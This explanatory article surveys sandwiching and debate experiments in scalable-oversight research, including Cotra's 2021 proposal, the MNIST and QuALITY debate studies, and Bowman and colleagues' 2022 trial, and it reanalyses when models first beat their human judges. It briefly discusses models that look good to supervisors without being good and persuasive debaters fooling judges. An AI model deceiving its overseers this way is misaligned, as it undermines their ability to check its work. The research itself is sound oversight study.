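# When language models first outperformed the human judges in sandwiching experiments

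## How sandwiching works and what counts as outperforming the overseer

Sandwiching is an experimental method in AI safety research. People who know less about a task than a language model does try to get reliable work from the model, and specialists who know more than the model then check how well they did. The method is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of the two groups. Researchers use it to study scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that are better at the work than their supervisors.

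The overseer, or judge, is the person or weaker model that must decide whether the stronger model's answer is right. The experiment only makes sense if the stronger model does better on the task than the judge does without help, and the difference is the oversight gap. Early experimenters often had to create that gap by hiding a text from the judge or limiting the time to read it. The date when models first outperformed their judges therefore depends on who the judges were and how they were restricted.

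### Cotra's proposal

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, proposed sandwiching in March 2021, using medical advice as her running example. GPT-3, which OpenAI had released the year before, had learned from a large amount of text about symptoms and remedies, and Cotra suspected that it could give better advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook. But GPT-3 continued a prompt with the kind of text that tends to follow it, and on the internet a question about a rash tends to draw a reply from somebody who knows no more than the asker. The problem was how people who understood less medicine than the training text contained could get the best advice the model could give, and how they would know when they had it.

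In Cotra's proposal, experts first train a model through demonstrations and feedback. People without that expertise then try to reach the same standard by some other process. For instance, software engineers might teach a model to write short functions, and people who cannot code would have to match the result. Or people fluent in both English and French might train a translation model, and people who know one of the languages and have only a dictionary for the other would have to match it. Cotra expected the non-experts to need a lot of help, such as models that explain technical terms or fetch and summarise papers, ways of breaking a hard judgement into easier ones, and better training.

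Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned this recipe into a protocol and ran a first, simplified trial of it at the AI company Anthropic. The protocol involves non-experts, a model and experts. The non-experts understand the task and make an honest effort at it, but they lack some skill or knowledge needed to do it reliably or to check the model's attempts. The model has most or all of what the task requires, yet performs well below the experts when simply asked the question. The experts can both do the task and judge it, and they take part only at the end, as a reference.

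The central rule of sandwiching is that the non-experts may not use any help from the experts, including anything the experts have already written. In the medical case, people with no clinical training may prompt the model however they like, retrain it, or ask it the same question in many different ways and keep only the answers that stay consistent. They may not call a doctor or open a medical textbook. The ban makes it harder to get good medical advice, but the experiment is a rehearsal for a time when the model surpasses doctors too and there are no experts left to consult.

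The alignment researcher John Wentworth pressed this point in a comment on Cotra's proposal. He thought by far the most likely failure was a model that looks good to its supervisors without being good, and he wanted the experts and any data from them kept out of training entirely. Cotra agreed and said she should have stressed this more.

Bowman and colleagues describe the work as two nested loops. In the inner loop, the non-clinicians try a change, such as a new prompt or a round of training on answers they have rated, then look at the resulting advice and adjust. They repeat this until they are convinced that the model gives sound advice. The difficulty is that they cannot check this themselves. The doctors review the model's behaviour only after this, in the outer loop, and compare it with that of a model they have trained under their own careful supervision. Any shortfall measures how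 far the non-clinicians' method failed.

In the outer loop, the researchers revise the method and have the non-experts repeat the inner loop. They finish by judging whether any method of that type is good enough for the task and, if none is, how often such methods fail and how harmful the failures would be. They hope to find a method that works on the first pass through the inner loop, without input from the doctors, on many tasks and with increasingly capable models.

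Bowman and colleagues simplified this setup in two ways for their own trial. Their participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and an existing answer key replaced the live experts. A key is much cheaper than a panel of specialists and lets researchers check answers immediately, but they can't use it to tell how well the model might have done if experts had used it. Researchers can score both the judge and the model against either the specialists or the key they wrote.

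*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) still uses the three roles. The non-expert is a user who wants a piece of software but cannot fully specify what it should do or reliably check what the model produces. The expert takes no part in the work until the end, then rates how closely the final document matches what the user intended.

### Why start in 2021

In 2021 experts could still supervise GPT-3, so nobody strictly needed a way to do without them. Cotra argued for starting work on one anyway, since people would eventually have to supervise, or find grounds to trust, systems more capable than almost everyone at almost everything. She thought the closest practice available was to have particular people oversee models that surpassed them in particular ways. Sandwiching requires a model that is more capable than some people at a task and less capable than others, and GPT-3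 qualified because it gave better advice than some humans and worse advice than others. The method would not work with the Go program AlphaGo Zero, which plays better than any human and probably makes moves that top professionals could not reliably recognise as good.

Cotra also expected practical benefits. Researchers had to learn which judges to hire, how to train them, how to word the questions and how to combine the answers, and she thought it better to learn this while models were too weak to do catastrophic harm and there was time to study what went wrong. More ambitiously, she hoped some methods would carry over to stronger models. If a method never drew on the experts and worked in several subjects and for people at several levels of skill, she saw no particular reason why it should stop working when the model moved from slightly below the best humans to slightly above them.

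Much depends on that last inference, and Eliezer Yudkowsky challenged it when he read her draft. He and Evan Hubinger, both then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, left comments in the first days of March. Yudkowsky objected that an experiment can succeed because of conditions that will not last. For example, the model might not yet be able to model human psychology in detail, or training might have put only light pressure on it to find answers that score well. The researchers might also have trained and tested it on the same sort of situation, whereas a much more capable system would itself change the situations it meets. He did not think the experiments were useless, but he wanted researchers to list such conditions next to the result and not to let anyone announce that they had solved the alignment problem.

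He objected more broadly to training models without understanding their internals. GPT-3 plainly contained medical knowledge, he argued, but nobody could say where, or make the model apply that knowledge instead of some other pattern it had learned. Feedback from human raters changes a model without revealing how it works inside, and he had more hope for methods that did reveal this. He thought sandwiching was a different project, closer to making a model perform better than its training data. But he did think it offered one good test, in which researchers build a system that does not fool easily fooled judges, then have judges who are harder to fool check whether it really worked. He said the test is good only while the model is too weak to fool the better judges, and only if the researchers do not try too many times.

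Cotra replied that there was room for both kinds of work. She had emphasized making people harder to fool because the problem was concrete and progress was easy to judge. She also added wording to the draft to stress that her general formula for such projects (pick a task at which a model could outperform some group of people, then find a way for those people to train it) was just one formulation. By the end, Yudkowsky endorsed "cautious relative optimism" as a description of his view of the general area.

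Hubinger worried that getting good medical advice out of GPT-3 would take researchers a lot of fiddly, medicine-specific work from which they would learn little about alignment. He wanted them to work directly on the general problem of getting a model to answer truthfully and report everything it knows. Cotra answered that usefulness was only a check on whether a team had picked a hard enough problem, and that researchers should skip the work of turning the model into a product. Her better argument was that researchers who worked on honest answers in general would drift towards correcting errors that people can easily notice, where there is no oversight gap. Hubinger said he had not considered this and found the proposal more convincing as a result, though he still expected a lot of useless product engineering.

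### Where the gap comes from

Cotra's examples all involve judges who lack a skill. This was hard to arrange in 2021, because it required a model that was better than the judges at something worth testing. One reader of the proposal soon suggested using people who could do the task, but giving them too little time or withholding some of the relevant facts. Many experimenters did something similar, including those who ran debates about a text that the judge could not see. An oversight gap may therefore come from a lack of skill, time or information.

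The judge may lack material that the model has seen. A mother is in a similar position when her son describes a novel that he was supposed to finish by Monday and that she has never read. He is no better a reader than she is, but he may have seen the pages and she has not.

The judge may lack time. For example, a tenant who has five minutes to sign a forty-page lease could miss the clause about the deposit, even though she can understand every clause and would find that one if she had a free evening.

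Or the judge may lack the ability to check a claim. If a mechanic tells a driver that the head gasket has failed, the driver can't tell whether that is true, however long they look at the engine.

The mother and the tenant face an information gap, which closes once someone gives them the book or the evening they lack. The driver faces a capability gap, which remains even when judge and expert have the same material and the judge has enough time. Researchers can learn about oversight from both. An information gap is easy to set up and adjust to suit the study, but a model outperforming a judge under one is weak evidence that models had overtaken anyone, because the experimenter created the judge's disadvantage.

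Specialist knowledge can involve both an information gap and a capability gap. A model that answers a question about tax law from memory has, in a sense, read something that the judge has not. The judge could be given the statute, but most laypeople would still struggle, because reading a statute takes training. Only the gap that remains once the judge has the statute counts as a capability gap, and its size can't be known without running the experiment. Studies also mix causes. The user in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* falls short through limited attention or lack of programming skill, and a single score cannot separate the two.

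Three sets of multiple-choice questions recur in this work, and they suit the study of different gaps. QuALITY tests comprehension of a story of about 5,000 words, with questions that a college-educated adult fluent in English should be able to answer after a thorough reading. MMLU consists largely of questions from practice tests for high-school, undergraduate and professional exams, and many of them require specialised knowledge. GPQA consists of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry that specialists wrote so that skilled outsiders would usually get them wrong even with a search engine. Someone who has the QuALITY story and half an hour to read it is unlikely to face a capability gap, because careful readers get most of the questions right. Extra time and web access help an outsider much less on GPQA, so a gap there is far more likely to reflect a difference in ability.

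### What moves the date of a "first"

Even when the cause of the gap is settled, two honest researchers can give the same event dates that are years apart, because "the model outperformed the human" leaves four things unspecified.

To begin with, which human? Cotra counted a model as "narrowly superhuman" if it could do better than some sizeable group, such as the people who do small paid jobs on the Mechanical Turk website. That is a low bar, and it was meant to be. The average member of a group is easier to beat than its best member, and the best member may be easier to beat than the whole group voting together. Suppose three judges each get 60% of a set of yes-or-no questions right, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

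0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

A model that scores 62% has then outperformed each judge but lost to the three judges voting together. Real judges tend to get the same questions wrong, so voting usually helps less than this. Bowman and colleagues reported both the average individual score and the score of a pooled answer. They pooled answers by multiplying the probabilities that participants gave to each option and choosing the option with the largest product, which gave confident participants more influence than hesitant ones. They also excluded one participant from each of their two groups who had outscored the model. This was reasonable for their purpose, because sandwiching requires participants who are less capable than the model, but an estimate of when models first outperformed people should include both.

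Whether a model outperforms its judges also depends on elicitation, the prompting, sampling or training that researchers use to get its best performance on a task. Researchers may get a higher score than a plain question gives if they put a few solved examples before the question, or have the model write out its reasoning twenty times and keep the attempt that a scoring model rates highest. Bowman and colleagues define a model as capable of a task if a small or moderate intervention, such as a handful of good examples or some further training, would make it perform well. A model's score under a plain prompt is therefore a lower bound on its capability, and an unchanged model can overtake its judges when somebody finds a better prompt. The date when it first outperformed them then moves back to the day the model was released. In sandwiching experiments, however, solved examples contain experts'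 answers, and a strict reading of Cotra's rule would forbid them.

A judge's unaided accuracy, the share of questions they get right without a model's help, means little without the test conditions. A QuALITY story usually takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, so a judge given five minutes will score far below the same judge given an hour. Web access similarly affects scores on tests of knowledge. Strict sandwiching experiments ban expert help, including anything experts have published, so the non-expert can't look up answers. The ban is appropriate for simulating future oversight, but it misrepresents the present, when someone with a strange rash can search for the cause. A model may therefore outperform a judge in an experiment long before it outperforms the same judge using a search engine.

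Finally, the human may have to solve the task or only judge an answer. Judging can be much easier than solving. Checking a finished sudoku takes a minute and filling one in may take an hour, so a model can be a much better solver than the judge while the judge remains a good overseer. But a judge who cannot follow the reasoning may do no better than chance. Chance accuracy also depends on the format. It is 25% on four-option questions and 50% in a debate, in which two models or people argue for opposing answers and a judge chooses between them. A score of 60% is therefore much further above chance on a four-option exam than in a debate.

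In 2021, Cotra distinguished between a model that does better than people can demonstrate and one that does better than people can evaluate. A language model had met the first, looser standard on a real task by 2020, when Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to summarise Reddit posts and its summaries were better than the posters' own. The workers who rated the summaries could still tell good from bad, so the model did not meet the second standard, and Cotra said she knew of no published work that had.

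## Experiments that created the gap by hiding a text or limiting time

### A judge with six pixels

Researchers worked with artificial gaps before Cotra proposed sandwiching. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems through debate, with a human judge awarding the win to whichever side gave the most true and useful information. They hoped that lying in these debates would be harder than refuting a lie. If so, people could get true answers from systems far more capable than themselves, because an equally capable opponent would expose any false claim.

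To test this directly, the three researchers needed debaters that were better than the judge at something, but in 2018 most AI systems were worse than people at most things. This was before GPT-2, and language models were too weak to debate, as Quanta Magazine explains. So the researchers gave the debaters information that the judge could not see, and limited how much of it the debaters could pass on. They described this as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more", and many later debate experiments rely on the same substitution.

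Their main experiment was a game played with images from MNIST, a standard collection of small pictures of handwritten digits. OpenAI, where all three then worked, called the game the simplest possible visual task. Both debaters could see the whole digit. One named the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing one pixel each until the judge had six. They chose which pixels to show but could not misreport them. The judge then decided which of the two named digits fit the six pixels better.

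No people took part. The judge was an image classifier trained beforehand to recognise digits from six random pixels, and the debaters were a search program that tried 10,000 lines of play before each move. The classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time when given six random pixels, while the honest player won the debate on 88.9% of the images. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

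The team made the game harder for the honest player by trying all nine false digits for every image and counting a win for the liar if any of them worked. But the liar had to name a digit before play began. When they dropped this rule, so that the liar won whenever the judge settled on any wrong digit, the honest player won only 74.4% of the time with six pixels. The lies that worked were mostly 8s and 9s, probably because debaters could reveal only pixels that belonged to the digit. A liar could pass off a 5 as an 8 because the honest player could not show the judge a gap in the stroke.

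Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could play a similar game with a photograph of a cat or a dog. Two players see the photo and argue about it in ordinary language to a judge who can't see it. Each player may reveal a single pixel. Suppose Alice truthfully says that a certain spot is the cat's green eye, and Bob, who has to argue for a dog, says it is a blade of grass. Alice points out that grass would also show green just above or below the spot, so Bob needs a new lie to explain why there is no green there. The researchers found it extremely hard to lie successfully, but they only played the game informally.

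### Ninety seconds with a story

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, used text instead of images and had people fill every role. They thought someone might need help with a question either because the text is dense and technical and takes expert knowledge to follow, or because it is long, though anybody could find the answer given enough time. They chose long texts, and took their stories and questions from QuALITY.

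The judges, 194 workers from Mechanical Turk, could open the whole story, but only for 90 seconds. Fourteen freelance writers had read the stories properly beforehand. For each question, one of them wrote a short argument for the right answer and another wrote one for a wrong answer, each with up to three quotations. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge picked their answer, and the bonus was five times as large for wrong answers because they are harder to defend. The judges answered some questions with the story alone, some with the quotations as well, and some with both the quotations and the arguments.

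Parrish and colleagues reported accuracy separately for three groups of questions, sorted by how they had picked the wrong answer. In the largest group, judges scored 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with the quotations added, and 71.7% with both quotations and arguments. The order was the same in the other two groups. The quotations raised accuracy by roughly 4 to 10 points, and the arguments, if anything, reduced that gain. It is not very surprising that the quotations helped, since judges had only 90 seconds and clicking on a quotation took them straight to that place in the story.

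It is less clear how much the time limit held these judges back. The typical judge answered after about a minute, before time ran out, and in pilot tests, limits of 60 and 120 seconds gave virtually the same results. Parrish and colleagues wrote that the limit made the task more artificial than they would like, and suspected that workers might have rushed even at 120 seconds. They paid 15 cents a question plus 40 cents for a right answer, so the judges had some reason to hurry regardless of the limit. A gap created this way probably depends on the judges' patience as well as the time they are given.

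The two writers in that experiment never answered each other, and the team wondered whether this was why the arguments had not helped. For *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore hired writers to add rebuttals. They kept the best 16 of 32 judges from a pilot and gave them five minutes per judgment, the limit Bowman and colleagues also set for QuALITY that year. Judges picked the right answer 74.8% of the time with the story and quotations, and 72.2% of the time when they also had the arguments and rebuttals. When the team raised the reward for abstaining when unsure, judges abstained on about a fifth of the questions, and the figures were 66.7% and 64.7%. None of these differences was statistically reliable. Bad writing doesn't seem to explain why the arguments didn't help, since the team's own raters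 gave a sample of them more than 7 out of 10 on average.

### Taking the story away

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) suspected in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that these judges paid little attention to the debaters because they had learned enough from skimming. The researchers therefore did not let their own judges see the story.

The 19 participants, all at New York University, took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student with six years' experience of Jewish legal argument. Debaters had the full story and could write up to 750 characters a turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the website marked as genuine. Judges could ask questions. After each round, they gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue, which lost them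 a few points. The debates were about questions that most readers given only 45 seconds had got wrong and all readers given unlimited time had got right.

Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge talks to a single person who argues for an assigned answer that is equally likely to be right or wrong. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a difference that was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). Dishonest consultants, those assigned the wrong answer, fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that ended in a wrong answer, the judge failed to get the key passage from a dishonest consultant, whereas in a debate the opponent can quote it.

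The team did not test judges without any help, but a judge who hasn't read the story can do little except guess. In 91% of the debates, the judge's opening estimate was between 45% and 55%, so unaided accuracy must have been close to chance.

They also replaced the student debaters with GPT-4. Judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies, a difference too small to detect. GPT-4 kept repeating quotations it had already used. It was also bad at lying, and judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer but only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Judges considered it a weaker debater than the students, even though it had access to the whole story.

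A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got much better debates from models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument, and another copy of the model chose the most persuasive one. Debates ran for three rounds and 900 words in total. Software compared every quotation with the story and marked those that matched as verified. The team selected 21 human judges from 30 recruits without using the answer key, and these judges made 953 judgments in the final test. Language models also judged the debates.

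People who saw only the question and two possible answers were right 60% of the time. This rose to 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate. Model judges were right 48% of the time without help, 54% with a consultant and 76% with a debate. Human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did, because optimising consultants for persuasiveness helped them most when they were arguing for the wrong answer.

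The oversight gap in this experiment was an information gap. A model judge with the full text scored 92.5%, while people without it scored 60%. In the original tests of QuALITY, people with the story and unlimited time scored 89% on its hard questions, and Khan and colleagues expected such readers to do at least as well on the questions they selected. Giving the judges the text and unlimited time would therefore have closed nearly all of the 32-point gap.

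### Why hide a story

Experimenters need judges who don't know the answer, but judges learn as they work. Someone who has judged fifty debates about chemistry knows more chemistry than when they started. Because Michael and colleagues used stories, they could let each participant judge only one question per story, so judges knew nothing about each new story. Fiction also keeps judges from relying on general knowledge, since nothing they know about the real world explains why a character in an obscure science-fiction story went back to the Moon.

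Hiding the text works less well when the judge is a language model. The stories are public-domain works on Project Gutenberg, and Michael and colleagues thought GPT-4 had probably seen them in training. Khan and colleagues' model judges scored the 48% above on the questions alone, about the same as guessing. Their human judges' 60% is slightly better than guessing, perhaps because the wording of the answers hints at the correct one.

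Experimenters also need to know which answer is right. For questions about a story, they can ask people who have read it and keep only the questions on which careful readers agree. These readers cost much less to hire than doctors or physicists. Even then, some official answers are doubtful. Michael and colleagues asked their debaters, who had read the stories, how correct the official answers were. The debaters rated them completely arguable 10% of the time and leaning wrong or worse about 3% of the time, so the team estimated that the best achievable score was about 92.5%.

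In 2022 and 2023, the main appeal of hiding a text was probably that it didn't require a model more capable than the human judges, since an undergraduate who has read a story is an expert on it compared with one who hasn't. Researchers still hide stories now that models are far stronger. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) did so because the judge then has only the arguments to go on, which makes the outcome depend more on how well the debaters reason.

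### What the unaided judge was missing

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, object to the way researchers measure the gain from debate. If a text is hidden, a judge who answers alone has less information than one who reads a debate. The judge who reads the debate may do better because the debaters argued well, or only because they passed on part of the text.

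How far this objection applies depends on what each judge had to work with:

| Experiment | Judge without the protocol | Judge with the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues | six random pixels: 59.4% | six pixels the debaters chose: 88.9% |
| Parrish and colleagues, one round | the story for 90 seconds: 68.0% | the same, with quotations and arguments: 71.7% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | the story and quotations: 74.8% | the same, with arguments and rebuttals: 72.2% |
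| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | question and answers only: about 50%, from opening estimates | a debate with quotations: 84% |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | question and answers only: 60% | a debate with quotations: 88% |

Irving and colleagues' comparison is the fairest in one sense, since both judges got six pixels. The debaters' pixels were more useful because they came from players who knew the answer, but this is the effect the game was meant to test. Only Parrish and colleagues separated quotations from arguments in their main comparison, and the quotations accounted for the whole gain. One would expect this if Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues are right, though Parrish's judges could also read the story themselves.

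The objection applies most strongly to the large gains in the last two rows, because the unaided judges saw none of the text. But access to the text can't fully explain the gains. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, debaters revealed 3.5% of the story on average and consultants 5.8%, but the judges did better after debates. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), judges were equally accurate after debates of one turn and two turns, although they saw different amounts of material.

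Most researchers have used consultancy as a baseline, which might seem better than giving judges no help, but Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues think it is also weak. In consultancy, the judge hears only the case for the wrong answer half the time. A finding that debate beats consultancy therefore shows that people do better when they always hear both sides than when they sometimes hear only the wrong one. They accept that this is worth knowing, but it does not help anyone choose between methods.

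The self-play experiments allow a rough check of how much of debate's advantage came from hearing both sides, because they included a "double consultancy", in which the judge hears a consultant for each side but the consultants don't respond to each other. On easy questions, judges scored 73.5% with one consultant, 82.2% with two and 82.5% with a debate, so hearing both sides accounted for nearly all of debate's advantage. On hard questions the scores were 56.7%, 62.0% and 65.7%, so it accounted for a bit over half of debate's 9-point advantage over one consultant. The remaining 3.7 points may come from the debaters answering each other.

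Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose a different measure, the agent score difference. Researchers run the protocol once with a model arguing for the true answer and once with it arguing for the false one, and each time they record the probability that the judge gives to the model's answer. The score is the logarithm of the first probability minus the logarithm of the second. If the judge believes the honest model with probability 0.8 and the lying model with probability 0.6, the score is

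log 0.8 − log 0.6 ≈ 0.29

A positive score means that a model trying to convince judges does better by telling the truth. A judge who hears no arguments can serve as a baseline even when the text is hidden, because the score measures how much the model gains by being honest rather than how much the judge learns. In a small trial on 100 school mathematics problems, the researchers gave some of the arguing models a calculator but never gave one to the judge. Debate scored highest, and consultancy scored lower than a judge who heard no arguments.

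This is a better way to compare methods of oversight, but it doesn't measure how far the judge is behind the model.

### Quotations and missing skills

A second problem would remain even with a better baseline. Khan and colleagues point out that their results depend on verified quotations. Without these quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a story in which that answer was true, and a judge who had never seen the real story would have no way to find out. Irving and colleagues had made a similar point in 2018, that debating whether a coin landed heads or tails is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. Later that year, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) raised the question of whether debate would work at all outside areas where people can easily check the facts.

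Quoting a story is useful because a judge who can read English can evaluate the quoted sentence as well as the debater who chose it. A less able judge could not do this. If two mechanics argued about a head gasket in front of a driver and both pointed to the same crack, the driver might still not know whether it explains the noise.

Experiments that hide a text give the judge a check that may not exist when the gap is one of skill, so their results probably make debate look more effective than it is. Later evidence supports this. According to a review of earlier results in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), debate beat consultancy when debaters had a text that the judge could not see. But when Kenton and colleagues let the judge see the same material as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat judges who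 answered directly.

The researchers who hid texts knew about this limit. Khan and colleagues wrote that the strong and weak sides in their setup differed only in access to information, and that future models might instead be better at reasoning. Michael and colleagues conceded that theirs was a limited notion of expertise, and that the result might not carry over to differences in reasoning or persuasion. But they thought hiding the story was more realistic than letting judges skim it, because language models have taken in far more text than any person could read, and their supervisors will often be like someone who hasn't seen the source. The debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story, so the judges can't have just read it in instalments. Michael and colleagues took this as a promising sign for questions that draw on more knowledge than a judge could learn.

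Khan and colleagues added that debaters in other fields can show other kinds of evidence, such as simulations in mathematics and experimental data in physics. They were less sure about knowledge that a model has absorbed in training and cannot trace to a source.

The defence works for a model that has only read more than its supervisor, because the model could show them the paragraph that settles a dispute, but not for one that has read the same material and understood it better. Carro and colleagues chose not to give their debaters a private text for a related reason. A private text reduces the difference between debater and judge to a single factor, whereas a stronger model may also be better at other things, including persuasion. They therefore used Claude Opus 4.5 for the debaters, and weaker models and people without expertise in the subject as judges. They acknowledge that benchmark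 scores are a limited measure of how much stronger the debater model is.

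## The 2022 experiment in which a model beat its unaided participants

Bowman and colleagues published the first sandwiching trial on 4 November 2022. Participants worked on two tasks. On MMLU, they saw the same exam questions as the model and had no time limit. On QuALITY, they had five minutes per question, too little to read the story. The model's best score was higher than the participants' average on both tasks. MMLU is therefore a candidate for an early capability gap, although the model's lead there was much less secure than on QuALITY.

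### Ten participants and one assistant

The model was an assistant with 52 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Anthropic had trained it on human ratings to be helpful. Surge AI, a data-labelling startup, recruited ten people, five for each task, and paid them at least $20 an hour. The participants earned nothing extra for right answers, but the researchers thought they all made a serious effort.

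Each participant answered 100 questions with the model's help and a different 100 without it. When unaided, they could not search the web or consult any other source. They rated their confidence in each answer on a five-step scale, from 25% (a blind guess among four options) to certainty, and then saw the correct answer.

The researchers also tested the model alone on the full question sets they had sampled from, about 1,500 questions for MMLU and 2,100 for QuALITY. In the plain condition, it received only the question and the four options. On MMLU, they also tried putting five solved questions first, but QuALITY's stories were too long for these to fit. Finally, they had the model answer from the best-rated of twenty attempts at reasoning, with the five solved questions included on MMLU.

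| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone, average | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Participants alone, pooled vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model, plain question | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, five solved examples | 61.9% | not run |
| Model, best of 20 | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants with the model, average | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Participants with the model, pooled vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, from earlier estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

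The human rows cover four participants per task because the researchers excluded one from each group. The model's best score beat the unaided average by 8.4 points on MMLU and 18.3 points on QuALITY.

### What the participants lacked

On QuALITY, the participants mostly lacked time. They would have had to read about 1,000 words a minute to finish a typical story in five minutes. The 93.5% in the table comes from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced the test. Its participants read 20 passages without a time limit and answered 367 questions, and the score is based on the majority vote of three readers on each question. The model beat the people who had only five minutes, but its best score was about 27 points below that of the readers without a time limit.

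Time may not be the whole explanation, however. While building the test, Pang and colleagues gave five people 45 seconds with the text for each question. On about half of the questions, a majority of the five chose the right answer. Bowman's participants had more than six times as long, and their pooled vote was also right half of the time. The two groups were different people, and only Pang and colleagues paid a bonus for each right answer. Still, it is odd that the extra four minutes seem to have helped so little. Perhaps a reader who can't finish a story gains little from reading more of its opening pages, or perhaps Bowman's participants didn't search as hard as people who could earn a bonus.

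MMLU is different because the participants could see everything the model was given. They did not know enough law, medicine or sociology, and more time with the question would not have helped much, so their disadvantage fits the definition of a capability gap.

The ban on web search makes this less clear. One sample question describes a deed that limits how a buyer may divide up farmland, and asks whether the restriction is an easement, an affirmative covenant, a covenant for quiet enjoyment or a negative covenant. The participant asked the model to define each term, then asked which one fitted, and chose the correct answer, a negative covenant. A law dictionary would probably have been just as useful for most of that conversation.

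The participants' notes suggest that this was typical. They learned to trust the model on facts and to distrust its arithmetic and longer chains of reasoning. So the model's advantage probably came mainly from its broader factual knowledge, which is the kind of gap a library or search engine is most likely to close. No group in the experiment had the web but not the model, so nobody knows how large the MMLU gap would have been for people who could look things up.

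MMLU also rewards broad knowledge. It covers 57 subjects, and few people know much about more than a handful. A model can outscore the average person overall while doing worse than a nurse on the medical questions and an accountant on the accounting ones.

### The two participants who beat the model

In each group of five, one person did far better than the rest without any help, scoring 84% in the MMLU group and 89% in the QuALITY group. Both participants beat the model's best result, and Bowman and colleagues left them out of all the published averages. The researchers could not fully rule out cheating, but from their other dealings with the two, they thought one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading.

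Putting them back is simple, since the published average covers the other four:

MMLU: (4 × 57.2 + 84) / 5 ≈ 62.6

QuALITY: (4 × 48.6 + 89) / 5 ≈ 56.7

The next table gives the model's lead, in points, over each version of the human score. A minus sign means the people were ahead.

| Human score | MMLU, plain | MMLU, five examples | MMLU, best of 20 | QuALITY, plain | QuALITY, best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
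| Average of the four kept | 0.0 | +4.7 | +8.4 | +10.6 | +18.3 |
| Average of all five | −5.4 | −0.7 | +3.0 | +2.5 | +10.2 |
| Pooled vote of the four kept | −8.8 | −4.1 | −0.4 | +9.2 | +16.9 |
| Excluded participant | −26.8 | −22.1 | −18.4 | −29.8 | −22.1 |

On QuALITY, the model beat every group score, whichever of the two ways it was asked. On MMLU, it won three of its nine comparisons with groups, tied one and lost five. In 2022, someone could honestly have used the MMLU results either to claim or to deny that a language model had outperformed people on that test.

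The exclusions matter because these two people were removed partly because they had beaten the model. If researchers remove anyone who outscores the model, the remaining participants' average will tend to fall below the model's score. The researchers list this among their limitations as a "real but unavoidable selection effect". The unaided averages therefore describe people chosen partly because they scored below the model.

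Such people made up one in five participants on each task, but with a sample of five, their true share among similar recruits could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 70%.

### Elicitation and pooling

The model's lead on MMLU also depends on the prompt. When the researchers simply asked for an answer, the model scored 57.2%, the same as the average participant. It beat that average only when the prompt included five solved questions with answers from the key. The researchers warned that these scores might be higher than anyone could reach without expert help, but they included them partly because participants also saw the correct answer after every question. On QuALITY, the model was 10.6 points ahead even with the plain prompt.

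Pooling helped the people a great deal on MMLU, where it added 8.8 points, and hardly at all on QuALITY, where it added 1.4. The scoring rule suggests why. When a participant chose an answer with 42% confidence, the researchers split the other 58% equally among the three remaining options before they multiplied the probabilities. Suppose three people choose B with 42% confidence each and the fourth is certain that the answer is C, which the researchers counted as 99%:

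B: 0.42³ × 0.0033 ≈ 0.0002

C: 0.193³ × 0.99 ≈ 0.0072

C wins easily, although three out of four people chose B. On an exam covering 57 subjects, a group may well include one person who knows the answer, and this rule lets that person overrule the others. On QuALITY, nobody in the group had read the whole story, so usually nobody knew the answer.

Participants' average confidence without the model on QuALITY was only 38%, so a fifth vote from the excluded speed-reader, who was right 89% of the time and knew it, could have decided most questions. The published figures are not detailed enough to calculate the result, but a pooled vote of all five might have beaten the model on QuALITY as well.

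Most builders of language tests would have used a pooled score as the human benchmark. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) reports that the human scores for SuperGLUE, a well-known set of language tests, came from majority votes. For one of these tests, the builders admitted only annotators who were at least 65% accurate, then took the majority vote of five. Bowman and colleagues, by contrast, removed their best annotators. By the usual convention, people still had a slight lead over the model on MMLU at the end of 2022.

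That lead was 0.4 points, which is far too small to distinguish from chance. A score of 66% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 4.7 points, which is roughly how much the score would vary with a different 100 questions. The standard error of the four participants' average is between 2.5 and 5 points, depending on how often they missed the same questions. The model's best lead on MMLU, 8.4 points, is therefore between 1.7 and 3.4 standard errors, so it could be solid evidence or fairly weak. The 18.3-point lead on QuALITY is at least 3.7 standard errors, so chance can't explain it.

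### An earlier human score on MMLU

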